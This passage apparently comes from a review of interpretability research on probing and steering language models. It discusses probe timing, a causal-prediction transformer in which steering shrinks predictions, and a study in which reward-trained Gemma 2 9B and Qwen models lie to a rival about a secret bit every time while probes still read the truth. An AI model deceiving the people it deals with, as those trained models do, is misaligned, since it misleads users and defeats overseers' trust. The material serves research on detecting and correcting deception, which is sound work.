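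Timing may also matter. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe scored only 54.4%, close to chance. The signal therefore develops as the model writes, so a vector taken from finished answers may partly reflect the consequences of a mistake. Timing cannot be the whole explanation, though, because vectors taken from the end of the prompt also failed.

The probe's confidence did not predict which questions steering would help. Its correlation with the effect of steering was −0.002 across individual questions. A small network trained to edit each state differently raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 wrong answers and making 104 correct answers wrong. This is tentative evidence that adapting the edit to each input can improve accuracy when a fixed shift cannot.

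A related probe was still useful for deciding when not to trust the model. Keeping only the 60% of answers with the highest reliability scores from the probe raised accuracy by 5.5 points. Taking the most common of ten sampled answers raised it by 7.4 points without discarding any questions, but required ten times as much computation.

### A limited effect in the right place

Such failures may occur because the experimenter edited the wrong part of the model. To check for this, Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, first confirmed the location by another method. The model was a small transformer with 25.7 million parameters, trained on invented worlds to read observations and predict what would happen if someone changed one variable. In the worlds where Xun tried to correct its predictions, the model follows the correlation in the observations instead of the causal effect, although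 a probe can recover causal information from its hidden states.

Copying whole hidden states at the observation tokens, from a matching run with the wanted behaviour, restored on average 89% of the intended change. Xun then replaced the copy with an added vector at the same place. For each problem, the vector was the average hidden state over the observation tokens in a run with the evidence blanked out, minus the average in the normal run. To score the edit, Xun fitted a line to the model's predicted effects against the true ones:

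| Strength of the edit | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.382 | 0.824 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.677 |
| 1 | 0.264 | 0.572 |
| Perfect predictions | 0 | 1 |

Xun set a target in advance of 0.08 or less for the intercept, and describes the results as levelling off well above it, but two strengths are too few to show that they level off. A more basic problem is that the slope moved away from 1 as the intercept improved. At full strength both had fallen by about 31%, as they would if the edit had multiplied every prediction by 0.69. The model still predicted the wrong sign for 21 of the 27 negative effects, down from 25. The edit seems to have made the predictions smaller without making them much more causal.

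Whole-state copying may have worked better because it kept the differences between tokens, which the vector averaged away. Computing a separate vector for each problem instead of using one fixed vector made almost no difference. The information may also be hard to change with any linear edit, since a small neural network distinguished the families of worlds from the hidden states with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.70 to 0.74 for a linear classifier. The copying test covered only 48 selected worlds out of 608, so its 89% is not directly comparable with the results of the shift.

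An earlier version of the experiment failed because the detector meant to apply the edit only where the model needed it never fired in the 2,400 test generations that needed it. The output was therefore identical to the unedited model's. The detector did fire in about 7% of cases where no edit was needed. Xun at first recorded the vector as the cause of the failure, until a check of the individual generations showed that the edit had never run where it was needed.

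### When a null result is uninformative

Even when the edit runs, the measure may be unable to detect its effect. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which a model has a secret bit and should tell it to an ally but give a rival the opposite value. After reward training, Gemma 2 9B gave the rival the wrong value in every test. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation could still read the true bit perfectly from the model's hidden states.

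Jayabahu added the probe's direction to see whether the model would start telling rivals the truth. The share of truthful answers stayed at zero at strengths up to about 9% of the typical length of a hidden state. It was also zero without the edit, so the test could not have detected an edit that made the model less truthful. The test could also miss small moves toward the truth, because an answer counts as changed only when the true letter overtakes the false one. If the false letter leads by 10 logits, an edit that cuts the lead to 6 raises the true letter's probability from 0.00005 to 0.0025 but leaves the score at zero. Measuring the gap between the logits would reveal the change.

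A second model, which was prompted to lie, answered rivals truthfully about 21% of the time, and only when the secret bit was 1. In those cases, it answered truthfully 42% of the time without an edit and 37% to 52% of the time with stronger edits in either direction. The direction therefore had some influence, which was detectable because the rate had room to rise and fall.

A null result from a zero baseline can still be informative if some other edit changes the score. In a reward-trained Qwen model that also lied to rivals every time, Jayabahu compared this direction with one from a probe trained only on conversations with allies. At a strength slightly above the typical length of a hidden state, the ally-trained direction made every answer truthful when the bit was 1. The other direction still had no effect, so the difference between the two vectors is real.

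It also shows again that the better detector can have less control over the answer. The ally-trained probe was nearly always wrong about the truth in conversations with rivals. With allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are the same, so the probe could have learned either one from its training data. If it learned the answer, its strong effect on the answer would be unsurprising, but Jayabahu's steering tests do not settle which one it learned.

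A null result from amnesic probing is also uninformative if the projection misses some of the information. When Jayabahu projected the truth direction out of the hidden states, the model's behaviour did not change, but a newly trained probe could still read the bit perfectly from the edited states.
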